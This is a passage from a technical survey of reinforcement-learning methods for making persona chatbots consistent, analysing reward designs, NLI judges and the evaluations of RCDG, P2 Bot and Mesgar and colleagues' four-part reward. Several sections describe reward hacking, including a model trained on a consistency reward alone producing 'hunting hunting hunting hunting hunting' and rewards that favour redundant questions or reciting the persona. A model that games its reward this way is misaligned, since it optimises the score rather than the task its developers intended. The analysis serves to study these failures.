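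The generator did not exploit $R_2$ in the most obvious way, by stating a persona fact in every reply. That would have driven the entailed share towards 100%, but it reached only 17%. The share of neutral replies (100% minus the last two columns) rose only slightly, from 74.7% to 75.7%. The generator may have fallen back on a smaller stock of phrases that seldom contradict anything, which would fit the drop in variety. The paper shows sample replies only from the complete system and its competitors, so it is hard to tell whether the version without the naturalness judge was exploiting the reward or simply writing worse sentences.

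Adding the naturalness judge repaired all of this damage and also improved consistency. With BERT, contradictions fell from 7.19% to 5.56% and entailment rose from 17.13% to 19.07%, even though the naturalness score does not depend on the persona and makes up 40% of the reward. A plausible explanation is that the NLI judge was trained on human-written sentences and is more reliable on replies that resemble them. By keeping the generator's language close to human language, the naturalness judge would also keep the consistency reward accurate.

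Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, later re-implemented RCDG without the naturalness judge, believing this would maximise consistency, and found no significant gain over supervised training. Song and colleagues' own figures suggest the opposite.

Some of the improvement in the complete system may come from the supervised updates. The system's perplexity fell well below that of the supervised generator, which is unusual for reinforcement learning but expected from longer training on human replies. The comparison does not include a version trained for the same time on supervised updates alone, which would have settled this. The versions with only a consistency judge presumably received the same updates and still got worse, so supervised updates on their own were probably not enough to keep the language from degrading.

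The accuracy of the NLI classifier made little difference to the results. BERT labelled 89.14% of the Dialogue NLI test pairs correctly and the small classifier only 81.26%, yet the complete systems trained with them differed by less than half a percentage point in both entailment and contradiction. Song and colleagues conclude that the NLI reward works regardless of the classifier's structure. Test accuracy may also matter little here, since people wrote all the test sentences.

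### Who scored the consistency

Song and colleagues thought it unfair to use BERT to evaluate a system that had been trained with BERT, so they used another NLI model, DIIN, as a "third party". But DIIN is less independent than this term suggests. They list its accuracy on Dialogue NLI as 88.84%, far above that of a classifier trained on image captions, so DIIN must have been trained on Dialogue NLI, as the two reward models were. The three models have different designs, but because they were trained on the same labels, they are likely to share the mistakes those labels lead to.

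There are probably many such mistakes. Welleck and colleagues had three people check each of the 16,500 test pairs, and at least two of the three agreed with the dataset's label for only 12,376 of them, or 75%. The training labels came from the same partly automatic procedure but were not checked this way. The procedure could link an utterance to a persona fact just because it contained a key word from the fact. A classifier trained on these labels may treat a mention of dogs as evidence of owning one, and a generator rewarded by one such classifier would then also score well with another. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, found that contradiction detectors trained on Dialogue NLI generalized less well to conversations between people and chatbots than detectors trained on contradictions that people had written deliberately.

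The rule for counting replies is also lenient. DIIN labels the reply against each persona fact, and if any label is entailment, the reply counts as entailed even if it contradicts another fact, so "i am 40 and i love my job" would count as a success. This hides some contradictions, and it could hide more in a system that has learned to mention its persona more often.

Song and colleagues checked DIIN against human judgment using 150 pairs of a reply and a persona fact from each of its three categories. Five judges scored every pair from 0 (definite contradiction) to 4 (definite entailment). More than half of the pairs that DIIN had classified as entailed averaged at least 2.5, which the researchers treated as likely entailment. They describe this as relatively good agreement, but a large minority of those pairs could still be doubtful. The check also pooled replies from all the systems, so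 it cannot show whether DIIN was wrong more often about replies from RCDG, the only system trained with rewards from a similar classifier.

Taking DIIN's labels at face value, RCDG still made real progress on contradictions:

| Source of the replies | Entailed | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no persona | 8.37% | 12.94% |
| Recurrent chatbot with persona | 13.27% | 12.19% |
| Transformer with persona | 14.20% | 9.00% |
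| RCDG with BERT | 19.07% | 5.56% |
| Humans | 48.00% | 1.16% |

A chatbot that has never seen the persona still agrees with it by chance about one time in twelve. RCDG learned to avoid contradicting its persona much better than it learned to talk about itself. It closes 63% of the gap between that chatbot and the human replies on contradictions, but only 27% on entailment.

The human figure also shows that maximising $R_2$ is the wrong goal. People who were playing a persona and trying to get to know each other said something that followed from the persona in about half of their replies. Most of the rest were greetings, questions and comments. $R_2$ always gives a persona statement a higher score than any of these, so a generator that maximised it would talk about itself far more than people do. RCDG was too far below the human level for this to become a problem.

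Song and colleagues also had people compare the systems' consistency, but found no statistically significant differences, because the judges labelled most of the sampled replies neutral. This result is weak evidence either way. If RCDG cut contradictions from about 12% to 6%, a hundred replies from each system would contain roughly twelve contradictions and six, a difference that often arises by chance. A reliable test would have needed around 300 replies from each system. The claim that RCDG is more consistent therefore depends almost entirely on DIIN.

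Five judges rated 100 replies from each system for quality, and the complete system scored highest. They gave 0 to a reply that contradicted the persona, ignored the message or was ungrammatical, 1 to an adequate but uninformative reply, and 2 to a relevant and informative one. RCDG with BERT averaged 1.20, the Transformer 1.12 and the recurrent chatbot with a persona 1.07. With so few replies, the lead over the Transformer could be luck. But RCDG's generator was an older kind of network than the Transformer, and nothing in the ratings suggests that its consistency made its replies duller or less relevant.

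## Rewarding both speakers for revealing who they are: P2 Bot, 2020

Song and colleagues' consistency reward compared a reply with the speaker's own persona, so it didn't reward asking the partner a question. Liu and colleagues designed a reward that could also credit questions. In their view, a good conversation between strangers leaves each speaker with an accurate impression of the other, and asking can contribute to that as much as telling. They called this goal mutual persona perception and named the system P2 Bot, short for Persona Perception Bot. In their example from PersonaChat, one speaker asks about recent movies, and the other replies that they don't watch movies and are "more of a writer", a persona fact that might never have come up without the question.

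They took the idea from cognitive science, where researchers had found similar patterns of brain activity in people who understand each other. The experiments behind this finding used storytelling. In one, described in *Interpersonal Agreement and Disagreement During Face-to-Face Dialogue*, researchers recorded a speaker's brain activity during an unrehearsed story and then played the story to a listener. The activity in the two brains matched more closely when the listener understood more. A recorded story involves no exchange, so the research is only a loose analogy for two strangers swapping personal facts, and it does not show that people enjoy a conversation more when both speakers reveal more.

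Bao and colleagues had already rewarded both speakers for revealing persona facts, but they detected the facts by matching keywords and used reinforcement learning to change only the choice of fact. P2 Bot replaces keyword matching with a trained network and uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model that generates the text.

### A model that writes and a model that scores

P2 Bot writes replies with a component called the Transmitter, which takes the persona and the conversation so far as input. Liu and colleagues started from GPT, a 12-layer language model pretrained by OpenAI, and trained it with two supervised passes through PersonaChat. Like Wolf and colleagues' TransferTransfo, the Transmitter also learned a side task of telling the real next utterance from a random one. The resulting classifier helps to choose between candidate replies and later supplies one of the rewards.

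The other part, the Receiver, takes no part in the conversation. It measures how closely a speaker's utterances relate to a persona, using two encoders that both started as BERT. One turns each utterance into a vector and the other does the same for each persona fact, in both cases by averaging the vectors of the words. The relevance of fact $l$ to utterance $n$ is the dot product of their vectors, scaled by the vectors' length $d$ (the number of entries):

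$$M_{n,l} = \frac{h_n \cdot f_l}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Ten utterances and five facts give a matrix of 50 relevance scores.

Liu and colleagues had no labels saying which utterance went with which fact. They knew only that a speaker's utterances should fit that speaker's persona better than a randomly chosen one. They therefore reduced each matrix to a single score $c$ and trained the Receiver to give the true persona a higher score than the random one, by a margin of at least 0.4:

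$$L = \max(0,\; 0.4 + c_{\text{random}} - c_{\text{true}}) + 0.0001\sum_{n,l}|M_{n,l}|$$

If the true persona scores 0.9 and the random one 0.3, the margin term is zero. If they score 0.5 and 0.3, the term is 0.2, and training pushes the scores further apart. The other term keeps most entries in the matrix close to zero, because an utterance usually relates to one persona fact or none.

A simple average of the matrix would be a poor choice for $c$. Raising it would mean raising every entry, including those for "i have two dogs" and a fact about skiing. The Receiver instead gives each utterance a weighted average of its row, in which higher relevance scores get more weight:

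$$g_n = \frac{\sum_l e^{M_{n,l}/\tau}\, M_{n,l}}{\sum_l e^{M_{n,l}/\tau}}$$

and $c$ is the average of $g_n$ over the utterances. The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose an utterance has a relevance of 2 to one fact and 0 to the other four. At a temperature of 10, $g_n$ is 0.47, close to the plain average of 0.4. At 0.5 it is 1.86, close to the maximum. Liu and colleagues lowered the temperature steadily from 10 to 0.5 during training. Early on, when the relevance scores are still unreliable, every fact has a say, and later the best match dominates.

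### Practice conversations with a frozen partner

After supervised training, two copies of the Transmitter talked to each other, each with its own persona. As in Lewis and colleagues' negotiation game, one copy was frozen while the other learned. The frozen copy spoke first, using an opening line from PersonaChat because the model struggled to write a good one without any prior conversation. Each speaker had three turns, counting the opening line. The learner sampled its replies word by word, which gave more variety than always picking the most likely words. Policy gradient then updated the learner.

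This stage used only 2,000 conversations, or about 6,000 replies from the learner, whereas the supervised stage had gone twice through roughly 131,000 human replies. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was about a sixtieth of the supervised one. The paper mentions no supervised updates during self-play, so these cautious settings may have helped protect the Transmitter's English.

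### Three rewards, and credit for the partner's answer

The learner's reward for each reply is $0.4\,R_1 + 0.1\,R_2 + 0.5\,R_3$:

| Reward | Weight | Judge | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$, language style | 0.4 | A pretrained GPT | The reply alone |
| $R_2$, coherence | 0.1 | The Transmitter's next-utterance classifier | The persona, the conversation and the reply |
| $R_3$, mutual persona perception | 0.5 | The Receiver | Each utterance and its own speaker's persona |

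$R_1$ is the average log probability of the reply's words, and $R_2$ is the log probability that the reply is the real next utterance. $R_3$ starts from the Receiver's score for the reply, $r(b_n)$, and adds a share of the scores for everything that either speaker says afterwards:

$$R_3(b_n) = r(b_n) + \sum_{k=n+1}^{3}\Big(\gamma^{2(k-n)-1}\, r(a_k) + \gamma^{2(k-n)}\, r(b_k)\Big)$$

Here $b_n$ is the learner's reply in turn $n$, $a_k$ is the partner's utterance in turn $k$, and $\gamma$ is the discount, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.5. The partner's next utterance therefore counts for half its score, the learner's next reply for a quarter, and so on.

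Suppose the learner asks "do you have any pets?" The question reveals nothing about the learner's persona, so it scores 0. The partner answers "yes, i have two dogs", which matches the partner's persona and scores 0.8. If everything said later scores 0, the question's total reward is $0 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

The rewards are on different scales, so a weight of 0.5 on persona perception does not mean that it supplied half of the training signal. If GPT gives each word of a reply a probability of 5%, $R_1$ is about −3, while the Receiver's score is a dot product with no fixed range. *COSPLAY* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a later system that adapted P2 Bot's self-play, puts its rewards on a common scale before adding them.

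To compute mutual persona perception, the Receiver is given both personas and checks each utterance against its speaker's persona. Despite the name, the score does not measure what either speaker has learned about the other, and it would be the same if the partner ignored everything the speaker said.

### Higher scores, on measures that hardly register the persona

Liu and colleagues added the rewards one at a time and tested each version on the revised personas, which share few words with the conversations. BLEU here measures how many sequences of up to four words the bot's reply shares with the human reply.

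| Version | Hits@1 | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, without a persona | 65.5 | 17.77 | 0.57 |
| Supervised | 68.7 | 18.14 | 0.56 |
| + language style | 68.4 | 18.32 | 0.60 |
| + language style and coherence | 68.6 | 18.41 | 0.61 |
| + all three rewards | 68.6 | 19.08 | 0.75 |

Self-play raised F1 from 18.14 to 19.08 and BLEU from 0.56 to 0.75, and most of each gain came with the persona reward. The F1 gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since the complete system's F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.07 over five runs.

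What the gain means is less clear. Removing the persona from the supervised model lowered F1 by only 0.37 points and barely changed BLEU, so neither measure depends much on whether the model uses its persona. On the original personas, P2 Bot reached an F1 of 19.77, ahead of TransferTransfo's 19.09, but the fixed nonsense reply that Dinan and colleagues had tried scores 20.5 on the same validation conversations.

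The comparison also has no version trained on the persona reward alone, because every version with self-play included the language-style reward. Song and colleagues had found that their consistency reward damaged the model's language when it was the only reward. P2 Bot's published results cannot show whether rewarding both speakers would also damage it.

Crowdworkers rated 200 replies each from P2 Bot, TransferTransfo and Lost in Conversation on a scale from 1 to 4. Lost in Conversation had won the human round of the ConvAI2 competition.

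| System | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 Bot | 18.9% | 26.3% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 2.62 |
| Lost in Conversation | 26.3% | 48.7% | 22.0% | 3.0% | 2.02 |
| TransferTransfo | 41.7% | 25.3% | 28.7% | 4.3% | 1.96 |

P2 Bot's lead is statistically significant, but the definition of the scale favours it. A rating of 1 meant a reply was merely grammatical, 2 that it also fitted the conversation, 3 that it was interesting and informative too, and 4 that it was consistent with the speaker's persona. A funny, well-judged comment that has nothing to do with the persona might therefore never get more than a 3. Song and colleagues' figures suggest about half of what people say in PersonaChat is unrelated to their personas. Replies that earn a 4 are close to what $R_3$ had trained P2 Bot to produce.

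P2 Bot still leads if we count every 4 as a 3. The means become 2.36 for P2 Bot, 1.99 for Lost in Conversation and 1.91 for TransferTransfo, so P2 Bot keeps roughly two thirds of its advantage. Xu and colleagues, who had no incentive to favor a competing system, also found that crowdworkers rated P2 Bot above TransferTransfo for fluency, engagement and consistency.

Both groups asked people to rate individual replies rather than chat with P2 Bot. A rater who reads one reply at a time is unlikely to notice when the chatbot repeats itself or asks for information it has already been given.

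### Repeating cycles and redundant questions

Liu and colleagues observed that, after many rounds of training, the self-play conversations sometimes fell into repeating cycles, as Li and colleagues' had in 2016, and the chatbots sometimes asked redundant questions. Liu and colleagues do not report how often either failure occurred. They suggest that the redundant questions might come from badly chosen hyperparameters, which are reward settings such as the weights and the discount.

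Another possibility is that the discounted reward itself encourages needless questions. Nobody has tested this on P2 Bot, so what follows is an inference from the formula. Suppose the partner's next utterance would score 0.2 if left to chance and 0.8 in answer to a question about pets. Ignoring everything after that, the learner's options are:

| Learner's reply | Its own score | Partner's next score | $R_3$ |
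|---|---|---|---|
| "i have two dogs" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| "do you have any pets?" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "i have two dogs. do you have any pets?" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A question on its own receives a lower reward than a statement, so the reward favours adding a question to every statement rather than only asking questions. The added question may lower the reply's own score, because the Receiver averages over all the words, but in this example it increases the total reward as long as that loss is less than 0.3.

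$R_3$ also does not depend on whether a question is new, because the Receiver scores each utterance separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. If the partner mentioned her dogs two turns ago, asking about pets again can draw another answer that scores 0.8. Similarly, a learner that says "i have two dogs" in all three turns gets the same reward as one that reveals three different facts with the same scores. Bao and colleagues' reward had penalised every such repetition. P2 Bot's coherence reward might in principle penalise redundancy, but its judge had learned only to reject random replies, and a question about pets in a conversation about pets does not resemble one.

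So the hyperparameters probably matter, but adjusting them would not remove the problem, because $R_3$ cannot distinguish a useful question from a redundant one at any value of the discount factor $\gamma$. Lowering $\gamma$ would reduce the reward for asking any question, including useful ones, and at zero the reward would no longer be mutual.

Experiments with similar rewards support this. Xu and colleagues rewarded conversations for touching on both personas and for coherence, and their model learned to ask a question in nearly every reply unless they stopped training early. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a language model to teach simulated students with different learning styles. They rewarded one version at every turn according to how confidently a classifier could identify the student's style. That version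 learned to prolong its conversations, and their quality fell. P2 Bot could not prolong its conversations, because their length was fixed, but it too could collect a reward repeatedly for the same information.

Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding only the improvement since the previous turn. When they measured improvement in log probability, the conversations did not drag on, and an automatic judge preferred them to the other version's 81% of the time. But when they measured it in plain probability, the judge preferred the conversations to those from ordinary training only 40% of the time, no better than the version rewarded at every turn. Rewarding only new information can therefore help, but it does not always produce better conversations.

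There is also evidence that dialogue models asked too many questions even without this reward. In the ConvAI2 competition, Dinan and colleagues found that TransferTransfo began a reply with a question word 107 times in 100 conversations, while people did so 12 times. Other models in the competition asked questions that their partners had already answered. None of this involved self-play, and P2 Bot's Transmitter closely resembles TransferTransfo, so P2 Bot's redundant questions may have come from supervised training. Counting questions before and after self-play would show whether the reward made them more frequent or only failed to remove them.

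Liu and colleagues also tried F1 as the reward and report only that the result was "far from satisfactory". A fixed string of common words can score well on F1, so a high F1 reward does little to steer a model toward sensible replies.

### Whether the Receiver can tell love from hate

The persona reward can only be as good as the Receiver. Liu and colleagues tested the Receiver by giving it a conversation and 32 personas, one of which was the speaker's own. It picked the right one 93.8% of the time with the original personas and 78.2% with the revised wording. A simple information-retrieval baseline scored 67.5% and 9.7%, and guessing would give 3.1%. The Receiver could evidently match meanings as well as words. In one conversation, it linked "I volunteer at the local pool" to the fact "I love being in the water".

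But in this test the Receiver could draw on all of a speaker's utterances, whereas during self-play it scored them one at a time. A conversation can also reveal a speaker's persona without being enjoyable. In the ConvAI2 competition, crowdworkers had a similar task: after a short chat, they had to tell their partner's persona from a random one. They succeeded 98% of the time with the chatbot TransferTransfo and 96% with humans, but they enjoyed talking to TransferTransfo much less, rating it 2.68 out of 4 compared with 3.48 for humans. Dinan and colleagues noticed that models often copied their persona facts almost word for word, which makes the conversation dull even though it makes the persona easy to identify.

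The test also doesn't show whether the Receiver can detect a contradiction. If a speaker whose persona includes "i love films" says "i hate films", the partner gets exactly the wrong impression, so a reward for accurate impressions should be low. The Receiver's training does little to ensure this. It was trained to score the true persona above a random one, and a random persona is usually about other things, such as horses or accounting, so the Receiver can get nearly every comparison right just by matching topics. The published tests don't check for this directly, so the argument that the Receiver may miss contradictions rests on how it was built and on experiments with similar models.

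The Receiver's design makes the distinction harder to learn, because it encodes the utterance and the fact separately and compares only the two finished vectors. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested search models on pairs of paragraphs that differed mainly in a negation. Each pair had two questions, one for each paragraph, and a model had to rank the right paragraph higher both times. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Every model that, like the Receiver, turned each text separately into a single vector scored below 12%, because it tended to rank the same paragraph higher for both questions. Models that processed the question and the paragraph together did better, and the best reached 50.6%. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with newer models, and again only models that processed the texts together achieved reasonable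 results.

The comparison is imperfect because those paragraphs were over a hundred words long, and a single "not" changes the average of a hundred word vectors much less than "hate" changes the average of three. The Receiver might therefore score "i hate films" somewhat lower than "i love films". But it would very probably still score it far above a remark about the weather, and the policy gradient would then reinforce the contradiction.

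Chatbots do produce contradictions of this kind. In *Will I Sound Like Me?*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2020) had three persona chatbots rank candidate replies, and all three ranked a contradictory reply first much more often than the reply a human had given. The contradictory replies shared less of the persona's meaning than the human replies did but slightly more of its wording, so a reward for relevance could easily score them highly.

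Self-play did not necessarily make P2 Bot less consistent. The supervised Transmitter already agreed with its persona more often than not, so a reward for mentioning the persona would mostly reinforce statements that agreed with it. Xu and colleagues' raters gave P2 Bot 4.31 out of 5 for consistency and TransferTransfo 3.83, although they also gave credit for taking the partner's persona into account. Nobody in either study counted contradictions before and after self-play.

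The training set of Welleck and colleagues' Dialogue NLI already contained about 19,000 pairs in which an utterance contradicts a persona fact because one relation was swapped for an opposing one, such as liking for disliking. Liu and colleagues could have tested the Receiver on these pairs or trained it on them. Kim and colleagues found a related weakness in their own method, in which an imaginary listener tries to pick out the speaker's persona from a few others. Their results varied greatly with the choice of the other personas. If the Receiver had been trained to tell the true persona from copies with one fact reversed, recognising the topic would no longer have been enough.

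## A four-part reward and what happened with one part alone: Mesgar and colleagues, 2021

P2 Bot's Receiver could match a remark to a topic in the persona, but it probably could not tell a true remark from a false one. Like Song and colleagues, Mesgar and colleagues scored responses with an NLI classifier trained on Dialogue NLI, and they added three other scores to the reward. They started from TransferTransfo, the model that had played a 40-year-old salesman and given his age as 50. They also trained the model on single parts of the reward and published an example of the resulting output.

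### Four sub-rewards

The full reward for a reply $r$ is

$$R = 0.40\,R_1 + 0.16\,R_2 + 0.22\,R_3 + 0.22\,R_4$$

$R_1$ measures persona consistency. The classifier compares the reply with each of the $n$ persona facts and returns an entailment probability $E_i$ for fact $i$. For a reply that contradicts nothing, the score is the average of these probabilities:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i$$

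Contradictions lower it.

$R_2$ measures topical coherence. It is the cosine between a vector representing the reply and one representing the partner's last utterance $u$:

$$R_2 = \cos(v_r, v_u)$$

RCDG had no such term.

$R_3$ measures fluency. A language model reads the reply, and the score rises with the average log probability it gives the reply's $T$ words:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\text{LM}}(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

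$R_4$ discourages repetition within the reply:

$$R_4 = 1 - \frac{\text{number of repeated words}}{\text{number of words}}$$

"i like dogs and i like cats" has seven words, two of them repeats, so it scores 0.71.

Mesgar and colleagues could draw on earlier work for their repetition and coherence terms. In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) had adjusted similar quantities without reinforcement learning, by raising or lowering the scores of particular words while a PersonaChat model was writing. They had crowdworkers chat with 28 versions of the model. Less repetition improved every aspect of the conversation that the workers rated. Making replies more related to the partner's last message brought no improvement at any of the three strengths they tried.

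Relatedness was a problem partly because a model can easily raise the cosine by listing related words. Asked about going out for coffee, the model with a moderate weight on relatedness answered "I do, usually at starbucks." With a weight about twice as high, it wrote "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." Even at the moderate setting, which the researchers had thought more responsive, crowdworkers rated the model a slightly worse listener and found that it made less sense. Bad replies can therefore score highly on $R_2$ too, so it is perhaps good that $R_2$ has the smallest weight of the four.

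$R_4$ covers only part of what helped in See and colleagues' study. They found that their model's worst repetition was of things it had said in earlier turns. A chatbot could mention its dogs in every reply without lowering its $R_4$ score, as long as no single reply repeated a word.

### Choosing the weights by word overlap

Mesgar and colleagues chose the four weights by F1, the word overlap between the chatbot's replies and the human ones. This is an odd choice, since F1 is barely affected by contradictions and favours the nonsense reply that Dinan and colleagues had tried. The weights that maximise F1 won't necessarily produce the most consistent chatbot.

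F1 is still useful here because choosing weights by it counts against settings that make the chatbot talk about itself much more than people do. If the human wrote "i am 40 years old" and the chatbot writes "i am 40 years old and sell cars", the chatbot's recall is perfect, but only five of its eight words occur in the human reply, so F1 drops from 100% to 77%. This check is loose because F1 only helps to pick among a few sets of weights. Once the researchers have fixed the weights, training raises $R$ without regard to F1.

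### The average against the maximum

Song and colleagues had scored consistency as the highest entailment probability minus the highest contradiction probability. Using an average instead changes which replies get the highest reward. Suppose three of the salesman's five facts are his age, his trade and his dislike of his job, and the classifier gives 0.95 to every actual entailment or contradiction and 0 to everything else. For simplicity, the average below subtracts contradictions at the same weight as it adds entailments.

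| Reply | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "what do you do for fun?" | 0 | 0 |
| "i'm 40 years old" | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| "i'm 40, i sell cars and i hate my job" | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| "i'm 50 years old" | −0.95 | −0.19 |
| "i'm 40, i sell cars and i love my job" | 0 | 0.19 |

Under the maximum, stating more than one fact doesn't raise a reply's score, but under the average each further fact adds another 0.19, so the chatbot scores highest by reciting the whole persona.

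Averaging also lets true statements offset a contradiction. The last reply in the table says something false about the salesman, but its two true statements outweigh the false one, so it scores as well as a truthful statement of his age. Doubling the penalty for contradictions would reduce the last reply's score to zero, but a third true statement would raise it above zero again. The average does have one advantage over the maximum: a reply that contradicts three facts scores lower than a reply that contradicts one, whereas the maximum gives both the same score.

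Even with the other three sub-rewards included, a reply that packs in three facts gets a higher total reward than a reply with one, unless it is much less fluent or much less similar to the partner's message. Each fact adds 0.4 × 0.19, or 0.076, to the total, so two more facts add 0.152. The longer reply repeats one word in ten ("i"), which lowers the total by about 0.022. To cancel the remaining 0.13, its cosine with the partner's message would have to fall by about 0.8.

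The same calculation shows that consistency affects the reward less than its weight of 0.4 suggests. In RCDG, stating a fact instead of asking a harmless question added about 0.55 to the reward. Here it adds 0.076, roughly as much as raising the cosine by a half. This smaller difference probably made training gentler, and it may be one reason the complete system did not end up just reciting facts.

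Wolf and colleagues had already seen a mild form of this trade-off in TransferTransfo, without reinforcement learning. When they gave the model's next-utterance classifier more weight in ranking candidate replies, the replies stayed closer to the persona but the conversation became less varied. They also had to filter out word sequences copied from the persona, because the ConvAI2 competition forbade copying. A reward for entailment encourages such copying, because repeating a persona fact is the most reliable way to entail it.

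### REINFORCE and the critic

*Deep Reinforcement Learning For Sequence to Sequence Models* (2018), a survey, explains that REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient method, is noisy because it uses a single sampled output for each estimate of the gradient. Mesgar and colleagues used an actor-critic method instead of the slow rollouts in RCDG. The actor is the chatbot, and the critic is a small added layer that takes the chatbot's internal state as input before each word and predicts the finished reply's reward.

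With $s_t$ for the persona, the conversation and the words so far, and $V(s_t)$ for the critic's prediction, the update is

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R - V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_t \mid s_t)$$

The critic learns at the same time, by moving its predictions towards the rewards the replies actually receive. This takes very little extra computation, because the chatbot has to compute its internal state anyway.

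The name covers more than one method, though. When Bahdanau and colleagues compared their own actor-critic with REINFORCE, one of their versions of REINFORCE already had a layer of this form, which predicted the reward from the policy's states and served as the baseline. In their actor-critic the critic does more: its estimates replace the observed reward altogether. Imagine that the salesman says he would love to be friends and adds that he is 50 years old, and that the reply earns 0.1. The critic had predicted 0.4 until the word "50" and 0.1 from then on. The weights on three of the words would be:

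| Word | One baseline of 0.4 for the whole reply | Observed reward minus prediction before the word | Prediction after the word minus prediction before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 50 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| old | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

A learned baseline avoids penalizing the words after the mistake, because by then the critic predicts a low reward. It still penalizes "love", which was not part of the mistake, but this evens out over many samples because "love" also appears in replies that end well. Comparing the critic's predictions before and after each word penalizes "50" immediately, but only if the critic is right. If the critic had not learned what "50" means for this persona, this method would not penalize any word.

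Mesgar and colleagues' critic has the form of a learned baseline, so their method is closer to REINFORCE than its name suggests. The observed reward stays in the formula, so an inaccurate critic makes training noisier but does not change the training objective. Bad behavior in the finished chatbot is therefore more likely to come from the reward, as in reward hacking, than from the critic.

### Consistency alone: "hunting hunting hunting hunting hunting"

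When Mesgar and colleagues trained the chatbot only on $R_1$, 34% of its replies counted as consistent with the persona, but repetition reached 36%. One reply was "hunting hunting hunting hunting hunting".

Policy gradient training moves a model toward behavior that raises the reward and is close to what the model already does. If a persona mentions hunting, a supervised chatbot will sometimes use the word, and replies that contain it will tend to score well. Training then makes the word more likely wherever it might fit. $R_1$ doesn't require the word to be part of a sentence, and it doesn't penalize repetition.

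Repeating a word such as "hunting" earns a reward only if the classifier labels the repetition as consistent with the persona. It probably will, because Welleck and colleagues labelled Dialogue NLI partly by matching key words, so a classifier trained on it can do well by detecting those words. The training data also contained no bare strings of repeated words labelled "neutral".

This output is both reward hacking and degenerate text, but it does not earn the highest possible reward. A word that matches one fact out of five earns at most about 0.2, while a fluent list of all five facts would earn nearly 1. The chatbot found an easy improvement, not the highest-scoring reply. Working out which reply would maximise a reward is therefore an uncertain way to predict what a model will do, so the packing argument above is uncertain too.

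Under the complete reward, a reply made of five copies of "hunting" loses more for repetition than it gains for consistency. Four of the five words are repeats, so the repetition term subtracts 0.22 × 0.8, or 0.176, while the consistency term adds at most 0.076. The fluency term alone might not have been enough to discourage this reply, because a language model can give quite a high probability to a fourth copy of a word after three in a row.

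Song and colleagues' version without a naturalness judge deteriorated less visibly, perhaps because supervised updates on human replies limited the decline. They also used the maximum rather than the average, and the two generators differ in size and training, so this comparison cannot show whether averaging made the damage worse.

### Fluency alone: 99% neutral

With only the fluency reward, 99% of the replies were neutral towards the persona. The language was fine, but the replies showed almost none of the chatbot's character.

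The average log probability explains this. Suppose the language model gives the four words of "how are you today" probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. Their average log probability is −0.8. For "i like to hunt" the probabilities might be 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.002, which average −2.4. The probability of "hunt" is so low because a person might like to do many other things. Persona facts contain words like "hunt", which are informative because they are hard to predict. A chatbot can therefore get a higher fluency score by leaving them out.

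This is a stronger form of the dull-reply problem in supervised training, because the fluency reward, unlike the supervised loss, doesn't require the model to give any probability to the unusual things people wrote.

If 99% of a chatbot's replies are neutral toward its persona, at most 1% can contradict it, so the chatbot would look very consistent to anyone who measured only contradictions. Researchers therefore need to report both the share of replies that express the persona and the share that contradict it, which can change for unrelated reasons.

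The two experiments give a good reason to use both terms. Rewarding consistency alone pushes the chatbot towards persona words and away from well-formed sentences, while rewarding fluency alone pushes it towards sentences without persona words. But the balance between the two depends on their weights, which Mesgar and colleagues chose by F1 score.

### The complete system, judged by people

Seven judges assessed 100 samples of the replies, comparing the supervised TransferTransfo with the version trained on all four sub-rewards. The last column shows the remainder after the other two, presumably neutral replies.

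| Model | Consistent | Contradictory | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 43.7% | 17.7% | 38.6% |
| Trained on the full reward | 52.7% | 14.0% | 33.3% |

Consistent replies rose by 9 percentage points and contradictory ones fell by 3.7. Mesgar and colleagues also report that language quality did not decline. This is better evidence than there was for RCDG, since Song and colleagues' human comparison of consistency was inconclusive.

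The strength of this evidence depends on whether we count verdicts or replies. If all seven judges rated every reply, the number of consistent verdicts rose from 306 to 369 out of 700. That difference is very unlikely to be chance if the verdicts are independent, but people judging the same reply mostly agree or disagree for the same reasons. If we count only the 100 replies, a 9-point difference could quite easily be chance. The actual strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two cases, and pairing the two models' answers to the same conversations would make the comparison more precise. The evidence for a fall in contradictions is much weaker, because a 3.7-point difference is borderline even if all 700 verdicts are treated as independent.

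On balance, the chatbot also improved more by talking about its persona where it used to say something neutral than by correcting facts it used to get wrong. The share of consistent replies rose by 9 points, while contradictions fell by 3.7 points and neutral replies by 5.3. Some of the added persona talk is surely welcome, but some may be the beginning of persona over-expression. The rate of consistent replies doesn't distinguish the two because it doesn't measure how many facts a reply states or whether the partner had asked about them.

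Training also made some replies worse. Of the replies that had been consistent before training, 14.8% became contradictory. Consistent replies had made up 43.7% of the total, so these new contradictions amount to about 6.5% of all replies, or nearly half of the contradictions that remained after training. Training therefore removed at least 10 of the original 17.7 points of contradictions, but the new ones reduced the net fall to 3.7 points.

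Some change would occur anyway, because a chatbot that writes a new reply may say something different by chance. Comparing two supervised models trained from different random starting points would show how much. Still, a chatbot that mentions its persona more often has more chances to get it wrong, so a rise in consistent replies can occur alongside new contradictions.

### Contradictions that people found and the classifier did not

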